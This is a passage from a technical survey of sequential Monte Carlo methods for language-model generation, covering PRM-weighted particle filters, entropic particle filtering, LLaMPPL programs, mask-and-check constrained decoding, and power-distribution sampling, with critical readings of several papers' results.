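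The low-scoring opening can survive resampling, but under the product rule it faces the same risk of elimination at every step. Suppose eight particles are split equally between two approaches that are equally likely to succeed, and the PRM scores them 0.9 and 0.3 after each of three steps. Under the product rule, with weights proportional to the scores, the odds against the second approach grow to 3 to 1, then 9 to 1, then 27 to 1. It is left with about 0.3 particles on average, so it has usually disappeared. Under the ratio rule, the later ratios are all 1, so only the first pair of scores matters and the second approach keeps about two particles on average.

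Overconfidence does harm when the PRM gives the two approaches very different scores at a stage when it has little basis for telling them apart. Uniform overconfidence does no harm. If the PRM gave both approaches 0.9 when each had a 50% chance of success, their relative weights would still be correct.

*Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* compared the PRM's scores for 1,000-token partial solutions to 128 MATH500 problems with each one's chance of success, estimated by sampling continuations. The scores were consistently too high, and a weaker PRM overestimated more. On AIME problems, the particle filter's weights became uneven within the first 50 steps. AIME solutions have roughly ten times as many steps as MATH500 solutions, so the sampler has many more chances to drop a good approach early.

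Treating the PRM's score as a forecast of whether the final answer will be correct is a reasonable way to test its calibration. But if the score is such a forecast, the product rule, which the paper's particle filter uses, counts the same evidence repeatedly. Some of the collapse may therefore come from the weighting as well as from the PRM.

The paper's pseudocode weights particles in proportion to the score, without the extra exponential that Puri and colleagues write. This matters a lot for collapse, because with the exponential no particle can be more than 2.72 times as likely to be copied as another, so the ESS at a single step cannot fall below about 79% of N. With weights proportional to the score, the ESS can fall to almost 1.

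### Entropic Particle Filtering

The paper's remedy is Entropic Particle Filtering (ePF), which flattens the weights when too few particles hold most of them. It computes the ESS after each step during the first half of the run. If the ESS is below N/2, it sets a temperature

τ = (N/ESS) × (1 − t/T),

where t is the current step and T the maximum number of steps. It raises τ to 1 if the formula gives less, then replaces each score V by V^(1/τ) and resamples. The temperature is highest early in the run and when the weights are most uneven.

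For example, four particles with weights 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01 have an ESS of 1.08, and ordinary resampling would give the first particle 3.84 of the four copies on average. One tenth of the way through the run, τ is about 3.3, which changes the weights to 0.55, 0.14, 0.17 and 0.14. This raises the ESS to 2.7 and reduces the first particle's average to 2.2 copies. The method also uses systematic resampling, which keeps the number of copies close to this average.

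The paper presents the flattening as a way to reduce variance and approximate the target better. However, a sampler that resamples with altered weights must carry a correction forward to keep the same target, for example by giving each surviving particle a new weight equal to its original weight divided by its flattened one. The ePF pseudocode has no such correction, so the flattening changes the target by giving early scores less influence over which solutions survive. This change may well help when early scores are unreliable, so the gains don't show that ePF samples more faithfully from the original target.

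The look-ahead variant extends each particle by one trial step before resampling, scores that step with the PRM, and multiplies the particle's weight by the score. It then discards the trial step and resamples. A partial solution that looks good therefore loses weight if its trial step is bad. The idea comes from the auxiliary particle filter of Pitt and Shephard (1999), which divides out the look-ahead factor after resampling. The pseudocode for the language-model version omits that division, so the look-ahead also changes the target distribution.

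### AIME results

The paper tests both versions on AIME 2024 and 2025, with 30 problems each. These are average accuracies in percent over budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 particles.

| Generator and year | Best-of-N | Particle filter | ePF | ePF with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2024 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 11.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2024 | 20.2 | 21.6 | 21.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2025 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
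| Qwen2.5-7B, 2025 | 15.8 | 19.8 | 25.1 | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2024 | 6.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2024 | 18.8 | 20.4 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2025 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2025 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 20.8 | 23.0 |

ePF beats the ordinary particle filter in six of the eight rows, and look-ahead improves on ePF in all four rows where the table includes it. But one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so most of these differences amount to less than one problem. The abstract's "up to a 50% relative improvement" sounds much larger. The biggest relative gain in the table is from 4.5% to 7.3%.

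The two largest absolute gains need checking because the paper reports the same five ePF accuracies (0.20, 0.23, 0.23, 0.26 and 0.33, one per budget) for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2025 and Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024. This could be a coincidence, but it looks like a copying error, in which case one of the two gains is unsupported.

The results also don't fit the paper's statement that ePF helps most with small budgets. ePF is ahead of the particle filter in all eight cases when the averages give more weight to large budgets, but in only four when they give more weight to small ones. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on AIME 2024, for example, ePF is behind at 2 and 4 particles, level at 8, and ahead at 16 and 32. One reason might be that with very few particles there is little diversity to preserve.

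Longer solutions seem to help. In a separate test of Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2025, with the model's built-in reasoning mode switched off, ePF scored 18.9% and the particle filter 20.0% with a limit of 4,000 tokens. With 12,000 tokens, ePF scored 38.9%, while the particle filter scored 26.6% and fell behind best-of-N, at 28.8%. The particle filter also tended to write shorter answers. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* attributes this to committing too early, but counting finished solutions repeatedly could have the same effect if the paper's implementation keeps them in the set.

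Methods that use the same number of particles can take different amounts of time. With 32 solutions per AIME 2024 problem and Qwen2.5-1.5B on a single GPU, the particle filter took 1.7 times as long as best-of-N, ePF 2.3 times, and ePF with look-ahead 2.6 times. Best-of-N could have generated perhaps twice as many solutions in the time ePF took. Look-ahead added relatively little time because it ran on only 10–12% of steps.

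### How much depends on the reward model

In these experiments, the PRM both steers the particles and chooses the final answer. It is also larger than several of the generators. Puri and colleagues report that a 1.5B model with four solutions overtakes GPT-4o, but a 7B model trained to judge mathematics guided every step. Best-of-N and beam search use the same PRM, so the comparison between methods is fair in that respect. The result against GPT-4o, however, depends as much on the PRM as on the sampler.

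Puri and colleagues tried four PRMs on 100 MATH500 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was consistently the best, and they used it for the main results. Another, EurusPRM-Stage2, did poorly with few particles but caught up as the number grew. This may be because having more particles makes it less likely that a misleading score eliminates every good approach.

Methods can rank differently across experiments even with the same generator and PRM. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, Puri and colleagues found that the particle filter scored 3.1 points higher than beam search. In the ePF experiments, which used a random 128 of those problems and a stricter answer checker, the particle filter scored 2.3 points lower than beam search (60.2% against 62.5%), and ePF scored 66.4%. The 2.3-point gap is only three problems, so neither result settles which method is better.

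ePF still beat the particle filter on AIME 2024 when the researchers switched to a weaker and more overconfident PRM. But flattening can only limit the damage from scores that are too far apart. If the PRM consistently prefers wrong reasoning, ePF will follow it too, only more slowly, and the paper acknowledges that its method can't repair a consistently inaccurate signal.

Another approach is to correct the scores. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) calibrates PRMs and uses the calibrated scores to adapt the amount of sampling to each problem. The ePF paper reports 26.4% for its own method and 18.3% for this one on the two AIME sets combined. Calibration needs extra data and computation before the sampler runs, but it addresses the cause of the problem, and a particle filter could also use the calibrated scores. Another option is a learned twist function, which is trained from the start to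 predict the final potential.

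## Writing the target as a probabilistic program

Reward models and twist functions need training data, but ordinary code can check many conditions without any, such as whether a query fits a grammar, whether a program runs, or whether a sentence contains a given word. Lew and colleagues built LLaMPPL, a Python library, for such cases. The user describes the target distribution in a short probabilistic program, which makes random choices and sets conditions on them. A general SMC routine then samples from that target.

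### From program to weights

A LLaMPPL program has a method called `step`, which extends the text by a token, a word or some other unit. The sampler calls `step` repeatedly for each particle until the text ends. Three statements inside `step` can change the particle's weight.

| Statement | What it does | Factor in the weight |
|---|---|---|
| `sample(dist)` | Draws a value from `dist` | 1 |
| `sample(dist, proposal)` | Draws a value v from `proposal` instead | dist(v) / proposal(v) |
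| `observe(dist, v)` | Treats the known value v as if it came from `dist` | dist(v) |
| `condition(test)` | Requires the test to be true | 1 if true, 0 if false |

For the rule that no word may have more than five letters, the core of the program is three lines:

```
token = self.sample(self.transformer(self.s))
self.condition(words_are_short(self.s + token))
self.s += token
```

Here `self.s` is the text so far, `self.transformer` gives the model's next-token distribution, and `words_are_short` is an ordinary function that the user writes.

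Lew and colleagues call the mathematical object behind such a program a Feynman-Kac Transformer model. It consists of

- an initial state s₀, usually the empty text;
- transition kernels Mₜ(sₜ | sₜ₋₁), which give the distribution of the text after one more step;
- potentials Gₜ(sₜ₋₁, sₜ), each the product of the factors that one call of `step` adds to the weight.

The target probability of a finished text is proportional to the probability that the kernels produce it, times G₁ × G₂ × … × G_T. Gₜ is the incremental weight from the sampling loop. Unlike φ, Gₜ depends on how the program draws its tokens, so two programs with different kernels can have the same target if their potentials compensate for the difference.

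### Why masking is not conditioning

The five-letter program wastes particles because it draws illegal tokens and then deletes the texts that contain them. A mask, the token filter described earlier, avoids this. If the masked distribution is the proposal, `sample` automatically corrects for the mask by multiplying the particle's weight by the total probability of the legal tokens.

Without that factor, the openings come out in the wrong proportions. Suppose the base model starts a two-token text with A with probability 0.9 and with B with probability 0.1, and the legal second tokens have a total probability of 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. Masking alone starts 90% of the texts with A, but only about 9% should start that way.

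The weights correct this. Out of 100 particles, about 90 open with A and get weight 0.01, for a total of 0.9. The other 10 open with B and get weight 0.9, for a total of 9. A's share of the weight is 0.9/9.9, or 9%. However, almost all the weight is now on ten particles, so the effective sample size is only about 12. Drawing 100 texts from the unmasked model and deleting the illegal ones would leave about 10, so the mask helps only a little here. The main problem is that too many particles open with A, and they do so one token before the mask has any effect.

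### Filling gaps and combining prompts

The same statements can express tasks that a mask can't, such as infilling, where the user supplies fragments of a text and the model fills the gaps. Lew and colleagues use the template "To tell the truth, every[BLANK] he[BLANK] to[BLANK] another[BLANK]."

Each step fills one gap. The program samples tokens from the base model, stopping after each one with probability one half, and may also leave the gap empty. It then appends the next fragment and multiplies the weight by the probability of that fragment given everything before it. A filling that makes the fragment sound natural therefore gets a high weight.

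The random stopping rule favours short gaps, because it produces a gap of h tokens with probability 1/2^(h+1). To cancel this, the program also multiplies the weight by 2^(h+1), which is 16 for a gap of three tokens and 2,048 for a gap of ten. These factors can make the weights very uneven. A user who prefers short gaps can leave the factor out, which makes that preference part of the target.

Another task is prompt intersection, where the text should be likely under two different prompts. The program draws each token under one prompt and observes it under the other:

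```
token = self.sample(self.transformer(self.prompt1 + self.s))
self.observe(self.transformer(self.prompt2 + self.s), token)
self.s += token
```

The target is proportional to the product of the text's probabilities under the two prompts. Z is the probability that two independent completions, one from each prompt, are identical. Each extra token multiplies the product by another factor below one, so this target tends to favour short texts.

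Drawing from only one prompt is inefficient when the prompts disagree. Suppose the first prompt gives tokens X and Y probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.9. If particles draw from the first prompt and are weighted by the second, most draw X and get weight 0.1, while the rest draw Y and get weight 0.9. A better proposal multiplies the two distributions, which gives 0.08 and 0.18, and rescales them so that Y has probability 0.69. Every particle then gets the same weight, 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26.

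Lew and colleagues compared these two proposals on two prompts, one of which began "My favorite writer is probably", with ten runs at each number of particles. The combined proposal gave a higher average log Ẑ. A higher average is better because its distance below log Z is an upper bound on the KL divergence of the sampler's output from the target.

### Cheap and expensive checks

A mask has to test every token in the vocabulary at every step. That is practical for a grammar but not for a check that runs a program or a simulation. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, therefore divide the potentials into two groups. Cheap ones go into the mask, and expensive ones, written Φ, score each particle only after it has grown. The weight update is

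new weight = old weight × L(sₜ₋₁) × Φ(sₜ) / Φ(sₜ₋₁),

where L is the total legal probability under the mask. The last factor is the same ratio of new score to old that suits a reward model's forecasts. For a yes/no check, it is 1 as long as the text passes and 0 when it first fails.

They tested the method on four tasks:

- **Goal inference.** The model translates a description of a block-stacking goal into a formal planning language. The mask enforces the grammar, and the expensive check simulates a given plan to see whether it reaches the stated goal.
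- **Molecules.** The model writes a new molecule in a text notation called SMILES. The mask enforces the notation's grammar, and the check tests whether the partial molecule is valid.
- **Data science.** The model writes Python code. There is no mask, because the model rarely makes syntax errors. The check runs the code written so far on a test case and looks for runtime errors.
- **Database queries.** The model writes SQL. The mask enforces the grammar, and the check tests whether each column belongs to the tables in the query.

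The base model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for data science and an 8-billion-parameter one for the other tasks. All weighted methods used ten particles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or, for molecules, the average drug-likeness score on a 0–100 scale.

| Method | Goal inference | Molecules | Data science | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.3 | 13.2 | 21.3 | 53.1 |
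| Mask | 8.6 | 18.9 | – | 55.9 |
| Mask, weights | 8.3 | 22.8 | – | 59.7 |
| Mask, check | 28.9 | 39.2 | – | 58.1 |
| Mask, weights, resampling | 40.1 | 20.5 | – | 59.6 |
| Mask, weights, check | 25.7 | 40.4 | 34.6 | 61.8 |
| Mask, weights, check, resampling | 41.9 | 57.7 | 40.7 | 62.0 |

"Weights" here means the factor L, which corrects for the mask. Without the compute-intensive check, L adds about four points on molecules and SQL and nothing on goal inference. The check adds about 20 points on goal inference and molecules but only about two on SQL. Resampling, added last, gains 16 points on goal inference, 17 on molecules and 6 on data science, and makes no difference on SQL.

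Some of these numbers are hard to reconcile with the theory. On goal inference, the mask with weights scores 8.3 without resampling and 40.1 with it. Both versions have the same target, so their scores should converge as the number of particles grows. Instead, the gap widens from 20 points with 5 particles to 53 points with 50. Unless the table contains a mistake, the version without resampling was still far from its target with 50 particles. The plan simulation also seems to add little once the sampler resamples, since it raises the score only from 40.1 to 41.9.

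Loula and colleagues also estimated how close each method's output was to its target, using one typical problem per task. Leaving out the weights moved the samples significantly further from the target on all four tasks. Resampling brought them closer on goal inference and data science but made no significant difference on molecules, where it had raised the score by 17 points. The gain on molecules may therefore have some cause other than more faithful sampling.

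With 5 particles, the resampling version matched or beat the version without resampling at 50 particles on three tasks. On goal inference, it needed 10 particles to do so. The computationally intensive checks took at most about 31 milliseconds per token on average. On SQL, the method did about as well as Lew and colleagues' resampling without replacement (62.0% against 60.7%).

The abstract's claim that small models outperform models more than eight times larger holds on three of the four tasks. On molecules, for example, a 1-billion-parameter model with the full method scored 51.7, against 18.9 for the 8-billion-parameter model with only a mask. On SQL, the larger model scored higher, 55.9 to 34.8. In these comparisons, the small model uses ten particles and an external checker, and the large model uses neither.

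### Checking only a few tokens

Even a moderately slow check is too slow to run on 100,000 tokens at every step. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, draw from the masked distribution without computing the whole mask. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw a token from the base model and check it. If it is illegal, remove it, rescale the remaining probabilities and draw again.
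2. Append the first legal token to the text.
3. Keep drawing from the tokens not yet rejected until another legal one turns up, which may be the same token again. This extra round serves only to estimate the weight.
4. Estimate the total legal probability as (1 − r)/(n + 1), where r is the combined probability of the tokens rejected before the first legal one, and n is the number of rejections in both rounds.

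The appended token has exactly the distribution that a full mask would give. The weight is an unbiased estimate, so the sampler's estimate of Z remains unbiased.

For example, suppose an illegal token has probability 0.8 and a legal token has probability 0.2. If both rounds draw the legal token on the first try (probability 0.04), the estimate is 1. If the illegal token comes up only in the second round (probability 0.16), the estimate is 1/2. If the illegal token comes up in the first round (probability 0.8), the estimate is 0.2/2 = 0.1. The average estimate is 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.2, which is the legal token's true probability.

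On a pattern-matching task, the algorithm typically checked two or three tokens per step. Without the extra round for the weight, it was about 50 times faster than full masking, taking 0.13 seconds per text instead of 6.91. This was the only task on which full masking was fast enough to test. The speed-up applies to arbitrary checks, since other tools can compile regular expressions and many grammars into fast masks in advance.

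Lipkin and colleagues then used the algorithm as the proposal in SMC, with 5 particles. They compared it with two 10-particle methods that draw from the unmasked model. One checks finished texts, and the other runs SMC with a check after every token. The scores are percentages, except for molecules, which use the same scale as before.

| Task | Base model | Fast mask, no weights | Check at the end | Check every token | Fast mask with SMC |
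|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 53.0 | 56.9 | 60.0 | 59.6 | 60.8 |
| JSON documents | 68.3 | 78.1 | 84.5 | 86.6 | 90.3 |
| Goal inference | 3.2 | 18.0 | 20.5 | 47.9 | 52.8 |
| Molecules | 15.0 | 56.8 | 53.9 | 54.9 | 56.8 |
| Patterns | 57.0 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 79.6 | 99.0 |

On molecules and patterns, SMC does no better than the fast mask alone. Lipkin and colleagues point out that the checks for these two tasks are exact, meaning that they allow a partial text only if some valid completion exists, so masking never reaches a dead end. Masking can still produce texts in the wrong proportions, as the example with A and B shows, but a score that only measures the quality of single texts may not reveal this.

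The molecule results also cast doubt on the size of the resampling gain that Loula and colleagues found. Both teams used the same base model, the same drug-likeness score and a validity checker from the same library. Checking ten finished texts scored 53.9 here, while Loula and colleagues' comparable method without resampling scored 40.4. Resampling added 17 points in their experiment, but going from checks at the end to SMC with checks at every token added one point here.

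At these settings, SMC with the fast mask took 5.3 seconds per SQL query, compared with 2.9 for SMC with a check after every token, and it was also slower on JSON and patterns. But when Lipkin and colleagues varied the number of particles, it reached higher accuracy in less time on every task.

### Controlling sentence structure

Some conditions can't be written as a simple rule, but software can check them well. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for generating sentences with a given grammatical structure. A user might ask for "there", a verb, an adverb, an article and a noun, and get "There is always a chance". Given the same request, GPT-4 wrote "There is clearly a big problem", which contains an extra adjective.

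The potential φ is the probability that a trained parser assigns to the requested structure. Because this parser needs the whole sentence, Xefteri and colleagues trained a second parser that reads left to right and used it as ψ to score unfinished sentences. The second parser is much less accurate, scoring about 69 to 72 on a standard test where the whole-sentence parser scores 95. This lower accuracy is acceptable because the final weight replaces ψ with φ.

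They measured success by F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the phrases in the generated sentence match those requested. With the base model as proposal and 20 particles, SMC raised F1 from 12 to 28 for GPT2-large, and from 29 to 58 for a version of Llama 3 8B trained to follow instructions. GPT-4 scored 53 with five examples in its prompt.

A better proposal made a much bigger difference. Xefteri and colleagues multiplied the base model's probabilities by those of a simple model that predicts each word from the required parts of speech. With this proposal and only 6 particles, F1 reached about 93. But the simple model had a limited vocabulary, and the sentences became repetitive, especially with GPT2-large.

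The method also forces each sentence to end after the required number of words. If no particle has a suitable word by then, the sentence can be incomplete.

### Letting a model write the program

Writing a good program takes some skill. *Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives this job to a language model. A large model, the Planner (GPT-4o), reads the task and writes a LLaMPPL program. A small model, the Follower (Llama-3.2-1B), generates the text as the program directs. If the program crashes, the Planner gets the error message and tries again.

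The program can use two prompts. The proposal prompt contains the full task, so the Follower tries to meet the conditions. The other, more general prompt asks only for a sensible, grammatical sentence. Each text's weight is its probability under the general prompt divided by its probability under the proposal. This favours texts that would also sound natural without the conditions.

Grand and colleagues tested this on COLLIE, a benchmark with conditions such as placing a certain word at a certain position, and on a small set of puzzles that included poems, budgets and travel plans. On the sentence tasks, every method except o1 was limited to 32 samples or particles. The table gives the percentage of texts that met every condition.

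| Method | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B alone | 4 | 60 | 8 |
| GPT-4o alone | 24 | 87 | 25 |
| Program that only checks finished texts | 11 | 79 | 25 |
| Step-by-step program, no resampling | 87 | 80 | 38 |
| Step-by-step program with SMC | 81 | 88 | 42 |
| o1 (a 2024 reasoning model from OpenAI) | 95 | 99 | 82 |

On sentences, the version without resampling does even better than SMC, so most of the gain comes from programs that build the conditions into each step. However, the resulting sentences are less coherent than those from the small model alone. A judge model rated coherence at 5.7 out of 10 with SMC, 5.3 without resampling, and 9.0 for the small model alone.

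On one task, which required a sentence to include certain words, success fell when the number of particles rose above eight. The general prompt doesn't mention the required words, so the model gives them low probabilities under that prompt. Suppose a particle's weight falls by a factor of 1,000 when "frisbee" is added. A particle without the word yet keeps almost all its weight, so the next resampling will probably remove the particle that has it. This is more likely with more particles, because there is a greater chance that at least one doesn't have the word yet.

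The target is sound, but the intermediate weights do not reward particles for meeting part of the condition. Grand and colleagues recommend steps that continue until the next required word appears, so that every particle incurs the penalty at the same time. But the Planner tended to write programs that resample after every word, even when its prompt contained an expert's program for the task.

### Where hand-written potentials fail

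To use any of these methods, the user must choose a step length, write a check for finished texts and usually another for partial ones, and supply a proposal. The sampler must compute the proposal's probabilities, or at least an unbiased estimate of the weight. It also needs the base model's token probabilities, so it can't use a service that returns only text.

The partial check is the easiest part to get wrong, because it must never reject a text that could still succeed. In SQL, for example, the column names come before the list of tables, so a check that rejected columns from tables not yet mentioned would discard almost every correct query after a few words. For Python, Loula and colleagues cut off the unfinished last statement before running the code, and they resample after each complete line instead of after each token.

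A correct partial check may still give little guidance, because it gives the same score to a text with a 1% chance of success and one with a 50% chance if neither has broken a rule yet. The difference appears only later, in the weights or in the number of particles that fail. A learned potential can estimate these chances earlier.

The check may also cover only part of what the user wants. Code that runs without errors can still compute the wrong answer, and even with the full method, 59% of the data-science solutions were wrong. More particles can't fix this, because they only bring the sampler closer to the target the program defines.

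For many properties, such as whether an answer is misleading or a story is cruel, nobody knows how to write the check as a short function. The user can use a classifier or another language model instead, as Xefteri and colleagues did with their parser, but its mistakes then affect the samples.

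## Using the model's own probabilities as the target

The targets so far needed something besides the base model to score the text, such as a reward model, a parser or a short program. The power distribution needs only the base model. It gives each complete text a probability proportional to

p0(s)^α, with α greater than 1.

In the earlier notation, the potential is φ(s) = p0(s)^(α−1), so the texts the base model is most likely to write have the highest potential. With α = 2, a text that was ten times as probable as another becomes a hundred times as probable. As α grows, the target concentrates on the single most probable text.

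Karan and Du (2025) proposed this target in *Reasoning with Sampling* as a way to improve a model's reasoning without training it. Developers usually improve reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Some researchers argue that this training mostly sharpens the model, making solutions it already tended to write more likely. If they are right, sampling from a sharpened base model should give much of the same benefit.

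### Why low temperature is not enough

People usually sharpen a model by lowering its temperature. Sampling at temperature 1/α raises each next-token probability to the power α, then rescales the results to add up to one. Because the rescaling happens at every token, it does not account for how the probability divides among later continuations.

Suppose α is 2, and a text opens with A (probability 0.6) or B (probability 0.4). A has ten equally likely endings, and B has only one. Low-temperature sampling chooses between the openings by squaring only their own probabilities, which gives 0.36 and 0.16, so it picks A about 69% of the time.

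The power distribution weights each finished text by the square of its probability. Each of the ten A texts has probability 0.06 and weight 0.0036, so together they have weight 0.036. The single B text has probability 0.4 and weight 0.16. B's probability under the power distribution is therefore 0.16/0.196, or about 82%.

If B is the correct solution, this raises the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 82%. But if B is wrong and the ten A texts are different wordings of a correct solution, it lowers the chance from 60% to 18%.

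### Karan and Du's sampler

Karan and Du use Metropolis-Hastings, a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method that repeatedly revises a single text:

1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens, sampling at temperature 1/α.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and regenerate everything from there on.
3. Accept the new version with probability R, or always if R exceeds 1, where R = [p0(new)^α / p0(old)^α] · [q(old) / q(new)] and q is the probability of generating that version's regenerated part.
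4. Do steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go back to step 1.

In the example, R is 10 for a move from an A text to the B text and 0.1 for the reverse move. The sampler proposes A texts more often, but it rejects 90% of the moves from B to A, so in the long run it spends 82% of its time on B. With enough revisions, the method samples exactly from the power distribution, but ten revisions per block may be far too few for long texts.

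The main experiments use α = 4. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, HumanEval (164 programming problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 difficult science questions). GRPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method, applied here to mathematics problems.

| Model and benchmark | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
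| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

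Power sampling beats low-temperature sampling in every row, but low temperature alone accounts for much of the gain. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, for example, low-temperature sampling provides 19.4 of the 25.2 points. Power sampling's 59.8-point lead over GRPO on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini is mainly due to the poor performance of the GRPO-trained model, which scores below the untrained one.

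On MATH500, the sampler generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. It is also slow because it must make its revisions one after another. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) replaces the revisions with sampled continuations, which are used to estimate how promising each next step is, and reports more than ten times lower latency.

### Power-SMC

*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) uses a particle sampler instead. The intermediate target for a partial text sₜ is p0(sₜ)^α, so a particle that draws token xₜ from a proposal q gets the incremental weight p0(xₜ | sₜ₋₁)^α / q(xₜ | sₜ₋₁).

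They prove that temperature 1/α is the best proposal among those that don't look ahead. Every proposal that covers the vocabulary gives the same average weight, but at this temperature the weight is the same whichever token the particle draws:

wₜ = Σ p0(v | sₜ₋₁)^α, summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

This sum is close to 1 when one token has almost all the probability, and small when the probability is spread over many tokens. Particles therefore lose weight at points where the model is uncertain about the next token.

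In the example, every particle gets weight 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 at the first token. At the second, the weights of the A particles are multiplied by 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and those of the B particles by 1. Out of 100 particles, about 69 open with A and have a total weight of 3.6, while the 31 that open with B have a total weight of 16. B's share is again 82%. As with masking, the correction comes one token late, and in a long solution it may come too late to save the better opening.

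The experiments use 64 particles and an exponent of α = 4. Every 64 tokens, the sampler checks the effective sample size (ESS) and resamples if it is below 32. The exponent rises gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens so that small early differences don't eliminate too many particles. The gradual increase doesn't change the final target.

The table gives accuracy in percent and the time per MATH500 problem relative to ordinary sampling. GSM8K is a set of school-level mathematics problems.

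| Model | Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | GPQA | HumanEval | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Low temperature | 62.8 | 77.0 | 29.3 | 72.0 | 1.2 |
| | Metropolis-Hastings | 70.6 | 84.5 | 31.8 | 76.2 | 28.3 |
| | Power-SMC | 71.5 | 84.8 | 33.3 | 78.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Low temperature | 69.0 | 77.3 | 27.8 | 52.4 | 1.0 |
| | Metropolis-Hastings | 74.8 | 81.5 | 33.8 | 62.2 | 18.2 |
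| | Power-SMC | 76.1 | 87.6 | 33.3 | 64.0 | 1.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Low temperature | 47.8 | 88.4 | 23.2 | 65.9 | 0.9 |
| | Metropolis-Hastings | 50.8 | 89.3 | 32.3 | 62.8 | 16.1 |
| | Power-SMC | 51.4 | 89.9 | 31.2 | 66.5 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Low temperature | 74.0 | 86.5 | 25.3 | 40.8 | 1.0 |
| | Metropolis-Hastings | 76.2 | 90.6 | 36.4 | 45.7 | 19.3 |
| | Power-SMC | 77.8 | 91.9 | 35.4 | 50.6 | 1.6 |

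Power-SMC scores higher than Metropolis-Hastings in 13 of the 16 comparisons and is much faster because a GPU can extend all 64 particles at once. However, it still computes up to 64 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. This extra computation would matter more than the latency on a server already busy with other requests.

On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy fell by 3.6 points without resampling and by 2.2 points without the gradual rise in α. Azizi and colleagues report that Power-SMC beats GRPO by 22 points with Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval. However, their GRPO score of 56.1% is the same as in Karan and Du's table, where the model without GRPO training scored 32.9%. In the Power-SMC experiments that model scores 64.0%, so the two setups are probably not comparable.

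### Keeping more diverse particles

Correct solutions can have low weights, so resampling can delete them. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) changes two parts of Power-SMC to preserve more correct solutions.

They replace the resampling scheme with Chopthin, which limits the ratio between the largest and smallest weights (here to about 5.8) instead of making all the weights equal. Chopthin splits heavy particles, leaves medium-weight ones unchanged, and randomly deletes some light ones, raising the weights of the light ones that survive. It is never more likely to delete a light particle than systematic resampling is.

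They also replace the final random draw with a vote. The program merges identical texts, groups the resulting distinct texts by answer, and returns the answer with the largest group. The result is no longer a sample from the power distribution.

They tested three models on five benchmarks, with 32 particles and α = 2. Chopthin increased the share of problems for which at least one particle was correct in 13 of the 15 model-benchmark pairs. The full method matched or beat Power-SMC's accuracy in 14, and its largest gain was 10.6 points. Most of the accuracy gain comes from the vote. With the ordinary random draw instead of the vote, Chopthin was better than systematic resampling in seven pairs, worse in six and tied in two.

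Ordinary sampling (a single answer at temperature 1) did surprisingly well with the newest model, Qwen3-4B, beating Power-SMC on four of the five benchmarks, including MATH500 (82.0% against 79.0%) and GPQA (39.9% against 29.8%). The full method scored slightly higher than ordinary sampling on GPQA (40.4%) but lower on the AIME problems (15.6% against 18.9%).

Baselines also vary a lot between papers. At temperature 1, Qwen2.5-7B scores 32.9% on HumanEval in Karan and Du's experiments, 64.0% in Azizi and colleagues', and 28.0% in Ahmadi and colleagues'. Differences in prompts or answer checking can evidently affect scores more than the choice of sampler, so only comparisons within one paper are very informative.

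### Measuring uncertainty with the normalising constant

The normalising constant Z of the power distribution is the sum of p0(s)^α over all texts. It measures how concentrated the base model is, not the probability of a behaviour. For α = 2, it is the chance that two independent samples from the base model are identical. In the example, this is 0.196, the same as for a model that chooses among about 5.1 equally likely texts.

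log Z / (1 − α) is the Rényi entropy of order α, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many texts. In *Free Lunch Uncertainty*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues (2026) point out that Power-SMC already computes everything needed to estimate this entropy, and they use the estimate to predict which answers are wrong.

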